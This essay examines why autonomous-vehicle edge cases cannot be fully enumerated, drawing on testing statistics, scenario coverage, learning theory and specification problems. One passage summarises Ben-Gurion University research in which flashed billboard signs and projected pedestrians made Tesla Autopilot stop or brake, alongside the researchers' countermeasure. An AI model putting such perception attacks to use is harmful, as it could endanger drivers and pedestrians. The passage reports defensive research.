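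How much false alarms matter depends on what they trigger. Emergency braking three times a minute would be dangerous, because other drivers would run into the back of the car. Slowing slightly would be less dangerous, but passengers would not put up with it that often for long. Breitenstein and colleagues also describe a use away from the road, in which a developer runs the detector over recorded drives to choose images for training and testing. Even this poor detector is valuable for that purpose. A developer who picked recorded scenes at random would have to look through about 100,000 to find a novel one, compared with about 5,300 if they looked only at flagged scenes. However, they would miss the 5% of novel scenes that the detector rates as familiar, and these may well include the ones where the driving network gives wrong outputs with the highest confidence.

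## Why driving more miles does not complete the list

One way to find edge cases is to drive until something goes wrong, fix the fault and keep driving. Koopman calls this "drive/fail/fix" in a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), and warns that it may never make a vehicle acceptably safe if there are too many different surprises. How well it works depends on how many kinds of surprise there are and how often each occurs, and neither can be determined from a fleet's failure rate.

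### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary fleets in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk for a NASA workshop. Each fleet meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average and drives a billion miles in testing. He arrived at a billion by supposing that a critical mishap happens once per 100 million miles and that a test should cover up to ten times that distance. A billion miles is roughly 25 round trips on every road in the world.

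| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Average encounters with each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds seen | Practically all | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after repairs | Very many, if the repairs work | 1.01 million |

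The last figure for the second fleet follows from the others. Repairs remove about 1,000 of its 100,000 kinds of surprise, which leaves 99,000, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Together these cause 0.99 surprises per million miles, or one every 1.01 million miles. The rate before the repairs was 1 per million, so fixing about 1,000 real faults has made the cars only slightly safer.

Real roads probably lie somewhere between the two. In a later post, *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Koopman suggests a 90/10 rule, in which the most common 10% of edge cases cause 90% of the problems. A fleet that starts with one surprise per million miles would then improve tenfold once engineers had fixed the common cases, but each further fix would achieve very little. That is good enough for a system that assists a human driver, since catching nine out of ten of the driver's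 mistakes is a clear gain, but a driverless car has nobody to handle the problems that remain.

### Estimating what has not yet turned up

The two fleets would look identical in a safety report, but their logbooks would not. The first is full of repeats, while almost every entry in the second describes something new. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way to turn this difference into an estimate, which Good published in 1953 and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) sets out in its general form. For surprises on the road it becomes:

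chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all surprises seen)

This works because an entry that is the only one of its kind in the logbook would have been new to someone who had only the rest of the log. The share of such entries is therefore an estimate of how often a surprise is new.

In the second fleet's log, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are each the only one of their kind, and about five kinds appear twice, so the estimate is 990/1,000, or 0.99. The first fleet has met each kind about ten times and almost certainly has no kind with only one entry, so its estimate is close to zero.

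This formula doesn't require a guess at how many kinds exist, and it also predicts how much the repairs will achieve. Dividing the 990 single entries by a billion miles gives 0.99 new kinds per million miles, which is the rate that remained after the second fleet's repairs.

However, the estimate depends on what engineers count as a kind of failure. If they log every undetected pedestrian under "person missed", the child in the yellow raincoat and a road worker bent over a shovel are two examples of one kind, and the estimate falls. If one repair doesn't fix both, the lower estimate is falsely reassuring. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) sensibly suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have dealt with it.

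Li and colleagues are mainly concerned with when to stop testing. A developer who re-estimates the probability of a new failure every week and stops the first time it looks low will sometimes stop when the estimate is low only by chance. They construct an upper limit on this probability that stays valid however often the developer checks it. They also show that the limit has to depend on the test results, because any useful limit fixed beforehand would be wrong for some distribution. A distribution with a heavy enough tail can keep the probability of a new failure near 1 however long the testing lasts.

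The method was tested on synthetic data and on records of AI coding agents, and has not yet been shown to work on vehicles. Its basic version requires test cases to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Failures are not independent when a storm confuses fifty cars in one evening, and the distribution changes when a service opens in another city. The method can correct for a known difference between test and deployment conditions, but a developer entering a new city doesn't know what that difference is.

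A single encounter may also be too few to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing estimate to situations that a machine-learning system has met fewer than some minimum number of times. If engineers need ten examples of a situation before they trust a repair, the second fleet has met almost no situation often enough after a billion miles.

### Where 275 million miles comes from

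Test miles can be used to count kinds of edge case, but also to measure how often vehicles crash, whatever the cause. In 2016 RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

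*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes RAND's method as a binomial calculation, and it is short. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If a fleet were as deadly as human drivers, with r = 1.09 deaths per 100,000,000 miles, its chance of driving n miles without killing anyone would be e^(−rn). For 95% confidence that a fleet is safer than that, this chance must be no more than 5%. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r, so the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death.

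In practice, according to RAND, this would take a hundred test cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Smith (2018) quoted the estimate in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message sent to a system-safety mailing list in March 2018, four days after the crash in Tempe.

Robotaxis have now driven 275 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reported 220.6 million through March 2026, and its total through June was 271.3 million. At more than 4 million miles a week, the pace Waymo gave in an earlier update, it would have passed 275 million in the first week of July.

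RAND's figure assumes no deaths in those miles, but there was at least one. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. This death has to be included because the human rate counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reported in September 2026 that Waymo did not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

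There is plenty of data on more common outcomes. In its own comparisons, Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets, and 0.67 crashes with any injury, against 3.77. An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described by Clubic, found 81% fewer injury crashes over 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024, although Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

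So data from more miles can show that a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do, which is strong evidence about safety, but driving those miles does much less to complete the list of situations the cars mishandle. Waymo drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, the second of Koopman's fleets would need about 340 years to encounter half of its 100,000 kinds of surprise.

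The mileage calculation also counts all the miles as evidence about the same car on the same roads. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to the same mailing list, objects that every software update and every change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience, and that the death rate for human drivers is hard to determine. In an extreme case, a developer might release new software every week and be able to count only the miles driven since the latest release. Four million miles without a death would then rule out only rates above 75 deaths per 100 million miles, about 70 times the human rate. A reply in the thread agreed that the assumptions are normally wrong but defended the calculation as a check, because if the miles are too few even when all of them count, the safety claim is certainly too strong.

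### Collecting traffic scenarios like football stickers

Developers can also divide traffic into a manageable number of scenario types and check whether they have seen them all. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this check as the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets of football stickers a collector must buy to complete the album. In their version, each sticker is a scenario type, such as a lane change, a cut-in by another car or emergency braking.

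If type i makes up a share p_i of all the scenarios a car meets, the expected number of scenarios before every type has appeared is

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − Π_i (1 − e^(−p_i x))] dx

Each factor 1 − e^(−p_i x) is the chance that type i has appeared by point x. Multiplying the factors gives the chance that all the types have appeared, so the integral adds up the chance at each point that the album is still incomplete. Rare types account for most of the result, just as collectors spend most of their money on the last few stickers.

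The developer's problem is harder than the collector's because nobody knows how many types of scenario exist. Hauer and colleagues therefore assume there is one undiscovered type, choose what share of scenarios it makes up, and simulate how many scenarios a car must record before it has probably seen every type, including that one. If the developer has recorded more than that and found nothing new, an undiscovered type that common probably doesn't exist.

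| Known types | Assumed share of the undiscovered type | Scenarios needed for a 99% chance of seeing every type |
|---|---|---|
| 15, highway | 1 in 1,000 | 4,608 |
| 45, highway | 1 in 1,000 | 4,594 |
| 45, highway | 1 in 10,000 | 46,561 |
| 45, highway | 1 in 100,000 | 512,982 |
| 30, city | 1 in 1,000 | 62,250 |

Tripling the number of known highway types barely changes the amount of data needed, but an undiscovered type that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as much data to find. This is the RAND calculation again, with ln(100), or about 4.6, in place of 3 because the confidence is 99%. The city row is higher because some of its known types are as rare as 1 in 10,000, and most of the simulation goes by before those have appeared.

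With 50,000 recorded highway scenarios, a developer could stop looking for new types that occur as often as once in 10,000 scenarios. But if a car meets one scenario per mile, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would meet a type of that frequency 400 times a week. To rule out a new type that occurs once in 100 million miles, the developer would need about 460 million recorded scenarios.

Hauer and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. They invented three of their four distributions, they assume that the recorded scenarios are independent, and they have no firm way to choose the share of the undiscovered type. They also point out that more driving in flat country won't reveal the scenarios found in the mountains. Koopman's *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* gives the example of a test car that misjudged its distance to kangaroos in Australia. The error arose because its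 software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground, an assumption that more driving on another continent would not have exposed.

Even a complete list of types does not show whether a developer has tested each one thoroughly. The child in the yellow raincoat, for example, belongs to an ordinary type, a pedestrian near the kerb, that would already be marked as seen on any list. Testing every variation within each type is a much larger job than listing the types. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* estimates that validation requires about ten times as many scenarios as developers can feasibly simulate. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing methods for choosing the details of each scenario still lack a systematic measure of when coverage is sufficient.

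### Why rare events teach a network so little

Even when the training data includes a rare event, it has little influence on what the network learns, a problem researchers call the "curse of rarity". Training reduces the network's average error, and a rare failure barely changes that average, just as the average detection rate hid the missed pedestrians in yellow. A tiny improvement on ordinary traffic can lower the average error more than fixing a scenario that makes up one millionth of the data. Rare events are also hard to measure. Estimating a rate to within 10% takes about 100 occurrences, which means 10 billion miles of driving for an event that happens once per 100 million miles.

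Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), writing for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology, give a mathematical account of the problem in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. They argue that common scenes make rare ones harder to learn, because driving often has several right answers. A car approaching an obstacle might safely pass on the left or the right, but the recording shows only the one the driver chose. Even after a network has learned both options, each new recording pushes it toward one or the other, and these random pushes disturb what it has learned about rarer scenes.

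Over T training steps, an example with probability p produces a useful signal that grows as pT. The random pushes partly cancel, so their effect grows only as √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network learns the example reliably only if this ratio reaches some constant, which requires T to be at least about 1/(dp²), so an example that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much training.

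They then assume that the frequencies follow a power law, in which the i-th most common example has a probability proportional to i^(−β). A β closer to 1 means a heavier tail. The error falls with the amount of data, T, as T^(−(β−1)/(2β)). With β = 2 the exponent is −1/4, so cutting the error to a hundredth takes 100 million times as much data. With β = 1.25 it is −1/10, and the same improvement takes 10²⁰ times as much. In a companion post, *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) estimate that reducing the error from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data.

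The derivation is sound for their small model, which has one hidden layer and uses data in which 90% of the examples are of one common type, labelled by coin toss. The enormous numbers depend on β = 1.25, a value they did not measure from driving data. They point out that it reproduces an exponent of about 0.1, which they attribute to the "Chinchilla" research on language models. But Hoffmann and colleagues, who published that research in 2022, fitted a data exponent of about 0.28 to the part of the error that more data can remove. With that exponent, a hundredfold improvement takes about 14 million times as much data, which is still a lot but far less than 10²⁰ times.

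The account also fits some parts of a vehicle better than others. The noise comes from choices with more than one good answer, such as whether to pass on the left or the right, so it is mainly a problem for end-to-end networks that learn to drive by imitation. A separate perception network with reliable labels should suffer less from it, because questions such as whether the shape at the kerb is a child have only one right answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recommend adding perception tasks to make the training signal clearer. The training data for such a network still contains very few images of children in yellow raincoats. Engineers can give those images more weight or collect more of them, but only after someone has noticed the gap, and some repairs have failed.

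### How heavy the real tail is

Koopman has presented his second fleet as an assumption from the start. In his 2018 talk, he put a question mark after the slide text describing the real world as heavy-tailed. In his 2026 essay, he writes that the distribution "might be" so heavy-tailed that catching enough rare events is impractical. He thinks the relevant question is whether developers can catch enough of them, rather than all, for the public to accept the remaining risk. He guesses that developers are at least a decade away from doing so, if they can at all.

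A developer could test the assumption by sorting the unexpected situations its vehicles have encountered into kinds and counting the kinds seen only once. Outsiders can't do this from Waymo's published safety data, which groups crashes into 11 types by how the collision happened, such as at an intersection or with a cyclist. The low injury rates don't show whether the assumption is true either, since a fleet could encounter new situations every day and still rarely hurt anyone because it drives cautiously.

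*Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* proposes tracking how often new edge cases arrive. Koopman suggests that a million miles without one is a sign that collecting more data is no longer worthwhile, but he warns that it doesn't mean the list is complete. The zero-failure formula supports his warning. At 95% confidence, a million miles without a new edge case rules out only rates above three per million miles, and both of his hypothetical fleets start below that rate.

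The weakest part of his comparison is the assumption that each repair fixes exactly one kind of surprise. The second fleet's 100,000 kinds might instead fall into 1,000 families of 100, with one repair fixing a whole family. In a billion miles the fleet would then meet about 63% of the families, and the repairs would reduce its rate to one surprise per 2.7 million miles, instead of one per 1.01 million. The tail is equally heavy in both versions, so the difference comes from how far each repair generalises.

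Mobileye's approach depends on repairs generalising widely. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the long tail huge but "enumerable", provided that software can describe each class of failure in words and find or generate many variations of it to train on. They have a product to promote, since the company announced two tools for this purpose on the same day in May 2026, in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026). The announcement also refers to "effectively infinite variation" on the road, and it excludes "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that they will practically never recur. Mobileye's claim is therefore about failures that repeat, but if Koopman is right about the tail, much of the remaining risk comes from situations that any one fleet will meet only once.

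## Why unusual situations cannot be fully described in advance

Mobileye's approach to the long tail depends on describing each class of failure in words. Four problems make this difficult, and more driving data would not solve them. Everyday categories such as "pedestrian" have no complete definition, and the right response to the same object can depend on context. Traffic rules have unwritten exceptions, many of them local. Streets also change, so a description that was adequate last year may no longer be.

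### What counts as a pedestrian

The people who label training images need to know what to mark as a pedestrian. The definition "a person on foot" doesn't settle whether to include a man sitting on a skateboard, a child on her father's shoulders, or a worker in a manhole who is visible only from the chest up. Koopman's list of local events that a driver has to know about includes Anthrocon, a convention in Pittsburgh where many people walk around in full animal costumes. A definition that requires a human outline would exclude someone dressed as a wolf, and a looser one might include an inflatable figure on a lawn. A developer can add a clause for each of these cases only after somebody has thought of it.

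Formal logic can make a definition exact without making it complete. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems*, describe a logical vocabulary for city traffic that includes this definition:

Bicyclist ≡ Human ⊓ ∃rides.Bicycle

One vocabulary, designed for searching recorded traffic consistently, defines a bicyclist as a human who rides a bicycle. Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing hers, would not count, and someone rolling along with one foot on a pedal might or might not. The vocabulary also states that every parking vehicle has zero speed, but this does not distinguish a parked car from one waiting at a red light. It defines a pedestrian crossing by its rectangular shape and German traffic sign 350, so a crossing that has lost its sign no longer fits the definition. These definitions work for searching recordings, but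 a car that relied on them alone would miss some cases.

A closed lane is even harder to define. A row of cones usually closes a lane, and so does a patrol car parked across it, as in the Waymo recall, but a single cone that has fallen off a truck does not. If the definition is too narrow, the car drives into a work zone. If it is too broad, the car stops for stray cones. Researchers writing in The Conversation have video of a self-driving car stopping because a cone was slightly out of place.

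The label "pedestrian" hides differences that human drivers use to predict what a person will do. Someone running after a bus, for example, is much more likely to step into the road without looking than someone marching in a demonstration. A developer could add "person running for a bus" as a separate category, but there is no obvious point at which to stop adding categories.

Developers can avoid writing definitions by training a neural network on labelled examples. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) argues that the problem remains, because developers must then show that what the network learned matches what people meant. The paper describes a network that rates part of an image as 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, the network gives 26% for a human and 67% for a road sign. An engineer can see that this answer is wrong, but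 showing that there are no others like it would require the complete definition that nobody could write.

### A hand on a stop sign

Even when a car recognises every object correctly, the right response can depend on how the objects relate to one another. Koopman compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign:

- The pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if that is what they want to do, and then go.
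- The pole is loose and a road worker is holding it. The car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to the side that reads "slow".

Unlike a permanent sign, a sign held by a road worker has a pole that isn't fixed in the ground, but this can be hard to see. Koopman lists other clues. The worker should be wearing a high-visibility vest, a construction zone may be in view, and the pole often rests on the road surface instead of beside the road. A detailed map may show whether the junction has a permanent sign.

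Each clue can mislead. The construction zone may be round the corner, the map may be out of date, and a worker on a lunch break may lean on a permanent sign while still wearing the vest. A rule combining all four clues would work better than any one of them, but would still fail in some situation its writer didn't imagine. An unsure driver can look at the person's face and posture, which could be added to the list of clues.

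Stop signs near schools add more cases. A crossing guard's paddle means "stop" only when the guard holds it out, not when it hangs at the guard's side, possibly upside down. The stop sign on a school bus applies only when it is extended. Koopman also asks what a car would do about a student at a street corner with a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt. A car that treated the shirt as a traffic sign might stop for no reason or fail to recognize the student as a person.

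### When the safe move is illegal

Suppose a van has broken down in a lane bordered by a solid line. Most drivers would check for oncoming traffic and cross the line, although the law forbids it. Burton and colleagues use this case to show how hard it is to specify behaviour that human drivers decide by judgement. An automated car that kept strictly to the rule would block the road, and a driver who didn't expect it to stop could hit it from behind.

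An engineer could add an exception that lets the car cross the line when something blocks the lane. A queue at a red light also blocks the lane, so the exception has to exclude traffic that is about to move. The car must then distinguish a parked vehicle from a waiting one, which it cannot do from speed alone. The exception must also exclude blind bends and a van whose driver is about to open the door. Each correction to the rule adds another category or context that has the problems already described.

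The European Commission's Joint Research Centre discussed such conflicts at a 2022 workshop. *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) summarises a talk there by the British consultant Nick Reed, who gave crossing a red light and exceeding the speed limit as further examples of violations that can make the road safer. He proposed giving the vehicle ethical goals that could sometimes outweigh a traffic rule, and reported that industry and experts disagreed about the matter in their responses to a British government consultation. The workshop's organisers concluded that breaking a rule is sometimes necessary for safety but that current regulation cannot allow for it.

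Local custom can change the right response without any change in the law. Koopman mentions the "Pittsburgh Left", in which the first driver waiting to turn left goes as soon as the light turns green, while oncoming drivers wait. An oncoming automated car that enters the junction promptly on green is driving legally but may hit a driver who expected it to wait. Koopman also lists the chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, families walking to worship on Friday evenings, and students who run across a busy road from their buses a few minutes before classes start. When the students cross depends on the university's timetable, which a description of the road is unlikely to include.

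### Streets that keep changing

Even a complete description of today's traffic would go out of date. Electric scooters are a familiar example of a recent change, and Burton and colleagues expect new forms of city transport and changes in how people behave around automated vehicles. Pedestrians who learn that robotaxis always yield may start to step out in front of them, a behaviour that could not appear in recordings made before the robotaxis arrived.

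Some people create new situations on purpose. Yuval Elovici and Asaf Shabtai of Ben-Gurion University, whose work Kriston and colleagues summarise, inserted a road sign into a digital billboard advertisement for a few milliseconds, which caused Tesla's Autopilot to stop the car in the middle of the road. An image of a pedestrian projected onto the road also made it brake. The attacks targeted driver-assistance systems, and the two researchers built a countermeasure that checks an object's light, context, surface and depth. Before the billboard attack, a test engineer would have had little reason to list a road sign visible for a few milliseconds as a driving condition.

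The vehicle also changes as it is updated. Participants in a 2021 edge-case workshop documented by Kalisvaart and colleagues doubted that even one system could have a closed set of edge cases, because any update, including new training data, changes which scenarios cause trouble. For example, an update that teaches a network to recognise yellow raincoats could make it worse at something it used to handle.

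### 95 trillion combinations

Even when a developer knows all the relevant factors, the number of ways to combine them grows very quickly. Suppose there are 20 factors, such as rainfall, sun angle, road surface and the speed of the car ahead, and each can take 5 values. The number of combinations is

5²⁰ = 95,367,431,640,625

or about 95 trillion. A computer cluster that ran a thousand simulations per second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

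A tester can settle for less and require only that every *pair* of values from different factors appears in at least one test. Heavy rain then meets a low sun somewhere in the set, and so does every other pair. This takes surprisingly few tests, because a single test fixes all 20 factors and so covers 190 pairs at once. The minimum follows from looking at just two factors. They have 5 × 5 = 25 combinations and each test can show only one of them, so no set of fewer than 25 tests can be enough. The same reasoning applies to larger groups:

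| Requirement | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|
| Every combination of any 2 factors | 25 |
| Every combination of any 3 factors | 125 |
| Every combination of any 4 factors | 625 |
| Every combination of any 7 factors | 78,125 |
| Every combination of all 20 factors | About 95 trillion |

With 20 factors, any set that covers every pair or triple has to repeat some combinations, so it is larger than the theoretical minimum, though still tiny compared with 95 trillion.

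None of these sets covers a factor that is missing from the list. If clothing colour is not among the 20, a developer could run all 95 trillion simulations with every pedestrian dressed in grey. Adding colour as a twenty-first factor would raise the total number of combinations to about 477 trillion, but the minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair would stay at 25. Testing a new factor against each of the others therefore takes little extra work once somebody has thought of it. The factor also needs the right values, since a tester who chose black, grey, blue, white and red would still miss the raincoat.

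### The case for a finite list

In *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, a German research group (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues) takes a more optimistic view. They accept that traffic has unlimited variety but propose to map it onto a finite, manageable set of "criticality phenomena", factors that explain why situations become dangerous. Examples include reduced friction, a hidden pedestrian and another driver ignoring the right of way. An edge case is then a combination of phenomena from this set.

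The method in *Criticality Analysis* (Neurohr, 2021) rests on the assumptions that the number of relevant phenomena is limited and manageable, and that each of them eventually leaves traces in a growing body of data. Researchers look for a factor associated with danger, work out how it causes the danger, and repeat the process until they can explain every strong association in the data.

A 2023 review by Neurohr and colleagues describes how the group searched for 166 candidate phenomena in 15,417 urban accidents from GIDAS, a database of German road accidents, and found 116 of them. A catalogue compiled after that search, which also covers sensor problems, had 299 entries by March 2022. The group calls the evidence for its assumptions non-conclusive and limits it to automated passenger cars with cameras, radar and lidar in German cities.

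Accidents tend to involve several phenomena at once. In the review's distribution, about 82% had four or more. Schoenawa and Neurohr, in *Identification and Analysis of Criticality Phenomena within the GIDAS database*, describe a fatal accident with 16 phenomena, including tram rails, worn lane markings, night, rain, dark clothing and a road user running a red light. Not all 16 necessarily contributed to the death. But if dangerous situations typically combine four or more factors, tests that cover only combinations of two or three will miss many of them.

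A short list of phenomena can also produce a very long list of edge cases. There are about 7.2 million ways to choose 4 phenomena from 116, and about 47 billion ways to choose 7. Many of these combinations make no sense or differ only in wording, and the catalogue helps researchers rank the rest by how much harm they do. The catalogue gives testers a good place to start, but there are far too many combinations to manage.

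The list stays short partly because its entries are abstract. "Occlusion" covers a truck, a hedge and a parked van, which is useful because the same cautious driving helps with all three. An entry such as "unexpected object" would cover everything anyone has failed to predict, but would give an engineer almost nothing to test. The claim that the list is finite therefore depends on how detailed each entry must be and, according to the review itself, on what the analyst means by "manageable" and "relevant".

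The second assumption, that every relevant phenomenon leaves traces in the data, is weakest for perception. GIDAS records accidents that human drivers had. Dark clothing ranks fourteenth in risk among the phenomena, with 126 injury accidents per billion kilometres. Yellow clothing makes people easier for human drivers to see, so a search of human accidents is unlikely to flag it, but Koopman's team found that a detector missed people wearing it. According to the review itself, such a database lacks near misses and situations that people handle easily but machines may not.

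For sensors, the group separates what an ideal camera could record from what a real one delivers. Engineers can work out the ideal camera's limits in advance, such as its inability to see through a truck. But according to the review, researchers can characterise the errors of real equipment and software only for a specific implementation, by generalising from the errors they observe. Researchers using the German method therefore also cannot describe these failures, which matter most here, until the system makes mistakes.

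The group claims that its catalogue has reached "saturation", meaning that new data has stopped producing new phenomena, but not that it is complete. It adds that new vehicles or regulations could end this saturation at any time. Like the estimate from single entries in a logbook, the claim applies only to the conditions in which the data was collected.

### Deducing cases or waiting for them

Japan's SAKURA project looks for edge cases by starting from the vehicle. Kalisvaart and colleagues report that at the 2021 workshop, Jacobo Antona-Makoshi proposed narrowing down edge cases by grouping them according to driving tasks and subtasks, the sensors involved, and the physical principles behind those sensors. For example, a camera needs light to travel from an object to the lens. An engineer can ask what might block, scatter or overwhelm that light, and identify dirt, fog and low sun without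 waiting for a crash.

This approach is well suited to glare and other sensor problems because physics limits the number of ways a signal can fail. It helps much less with the yellow raincoat, which the camera records correctly, and not at all with the Pittsburgh Left.

The workshop's organisers divide approaches to edge cases into two groups. SAKURA and the German project, along with speakers from BMW and the University of Warwick, try to deduce edge cases by systematic analysis. Koopman and Tesla treat new edge cases as "unpredictable or unforeseen by definition" and look for them by monitoring vehicles on the road.

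Defining edge cases as unforeseen means that no list can contain one, but it does not establish how many dangerous situations a careful analyst would miss. Some surprises were easy to foresee. For example, a developer who had asked what people wear in the rain would probably have thought of yellow coats. Benoit Vanholme of BMW asked the workshop the more useful question of whether specific influencing factors cause a system's dangerous defects or the defects occur more or less at random. Analysis can find many of the defects in advance if specific factors cause them, but only tests and monitoring of the actual system will find those that depend on accidents of training, such as which colours happened to appear on which objects.

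Both kinds of defect exist, so the two approaches work better together than either does alone. Deduction works better for sensor limits and for dangers already familiar from human driving. Learned errors, local customs and new objects have to be found mainly through observation, which means that some surprises will happen before anyone can plan for them.

Nobody at the workshop could say how many edge cases a complete catalogue would contain. Wolfram Klar of AustriaTech, the agency that oversees automated-vehicle tests in Austria, wanted a shared catalogue that every vehicle would face before receiving a test certificate. Asked how many cases it would contain, he said as few as possible but as many as necessary. Participants also saw a commercial benefit in it, because a manufacturer that had passed might face less liability after a crash, though this benefit does not depend on the catalogue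 being complete.

### The semantic gap

Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its written specification requires. They trace the gap to three causes: an environment too complex to describe, a system too complex to predict, and the transfer to the system of decisions that people used to make by judgement.

The road worker's stop sign shows how the gap can cause harm. A specification might require the car to stop at every stop sign, give way to other traffic and proceed when the road is clear. A car that stops at the worker's sign, waits until it sees no traffic and then drives into the work zone meets every requirement. Its designers intended it to obey the worker but did not include that in the specification.

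Testing against the specification cannot expose this error, because the car passes. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) states more generally that a safety function can act exactly as specified and still be unsafe in an unforeseen edge case. According to *Safe AI* (2022), the gap also leads to inadequate acceptance criteria and reduces confidence that a safety argument reflects the system's actual safety.

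Developers can narrow the gap by restricting what the system does. Burton and colleagues describe three ways: keeping the vehicle to well-mapped streets or a few well-understood manoeuvres, using machine learning only for limited tasks with other sensors as a check, and handing difficult decisions back to a person or stopping at the roadside. Each has drawbacks. For example, a car that may not overtake needs no rule about solid lines, but it will wait behind the broken-down van. Burton and colleagues expect developers to relax such restrictions gradually as evidence accumulates, and to keep amending the specification after release.

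### Human drivers as the specification

People handle most unfamiliar situations without a written list, so a developer could require the vehicle to do at least as well as a person. Kalisvaart and colleagues describe one version of this standard from Christoph Feichtinger of Digitrans, an Austrian testing organisation. For each scenario, his team works out the most that a human driver could legally and physically manage, and requires the automated vehicle to match it. If a child runs out so late that no careful driver could stop, the vehicle does not have to stop either. The standard is clear and a court could understand it, but developers still need a list of scenarios because they have to work out the limit for each one.

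Another version compares outcomes. Neurohr and colleagues estimate the human risk associated with a phenomenon as

risk = P(phenomenon) × P(accident | phenomenon) × P(severity | accident, phenomenon)

where each term after the first is a probability given what stands to the right of the bar. For situations in which something blocks the view, German data give about 189 injury accidents per billion kilometres driven in cities. About 17% of these cause serious injury or death, which makes about 33 per billion kilometres. An automated fleet should stay below that figure. By the zero-failure formula, it would have to drive about 90 million kilometres without a single such accident to show this with 95% confidence.

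An outcome target covers situations that nobody has listed, because a crash counts whatever caused it. But it gives an engineer no guidance about what the car should do at the worker's stop sign, and it reveals a mistake only after someone has been hurt. Comparing the car with human drivers can also lead engineers to choose the wrong tests. Kriston and colleagues report their workshop's view that a vehicle's edge cases can be very different from a human driver's, so tests based on what people find hard may be misleading.

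### "Reasonably foreseeable" as a legal test

A regulator has to decide how much a developer should have anticipated. It could require safe behaviour only in situations that are reasonably foreseeable. Kalisvaart and colleagues attribute this approach to Japan in the United Nations working group on validation methods for automated driving, and describe it as looking at the tail of a distribution. For example, a regulator could measure how closely other cars cut in on a motorway, and require an automated vehicle to cope with all but the most extreme cases. Antona-Makoshi told a workshop that the approach needs clear definitions of what is reasonably foreseeable and what risk society will accept.

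The foreseeability test works best for measurable quantities. For example, the gaps left by cars that cut in have a distribution, so a regulator can choose a cut-off and defend it. A hand on a stop sign involves no such quantity, so someone has to judge whether a competent developer would have thought of it. That judgement changes over time, because a failure is foreseeable once it has made the news.

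Under this test, a situation can be reasonably foreseeable even if a particular team failed to foresee it. Developers should expect people in yellow raincoats on a wet street, so a developer could not easily excuse failing to detect someone wearing one by pointing out that its training data came from a sunny city. But vague wording also creates a risk for careful developers. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) warns that a system may conform to one interpretation of an imprecise requirement and the regulator may then adopt another.

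International standards make some use of the listing approach. According to Neurohr and colleagues, ISO 34502, a framework for evaluating automated driving through test scenarios, describes the German criticality analysis in an annex. In a talk summarised by Kriston and colleagues, Koopman proposed dividing a large operational design domain into many small ones, citing two sections of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. His slides on braking show why this could help. Tyre friction is about 0.75 on dry concrete, 0.2 on snow and 0.1 on ice, so a car travelling at 50 km/h needs at least 13, 49 and 98 metres respectively to stop. A single following distance for all three surfaces would be either dangerously short on ice or far too long on concrete. With separate domains, the developer can state the assumptions for each and has a reason to make the car slow down when it cannot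 tell which domain it is in, but the car still has to detect the ice.

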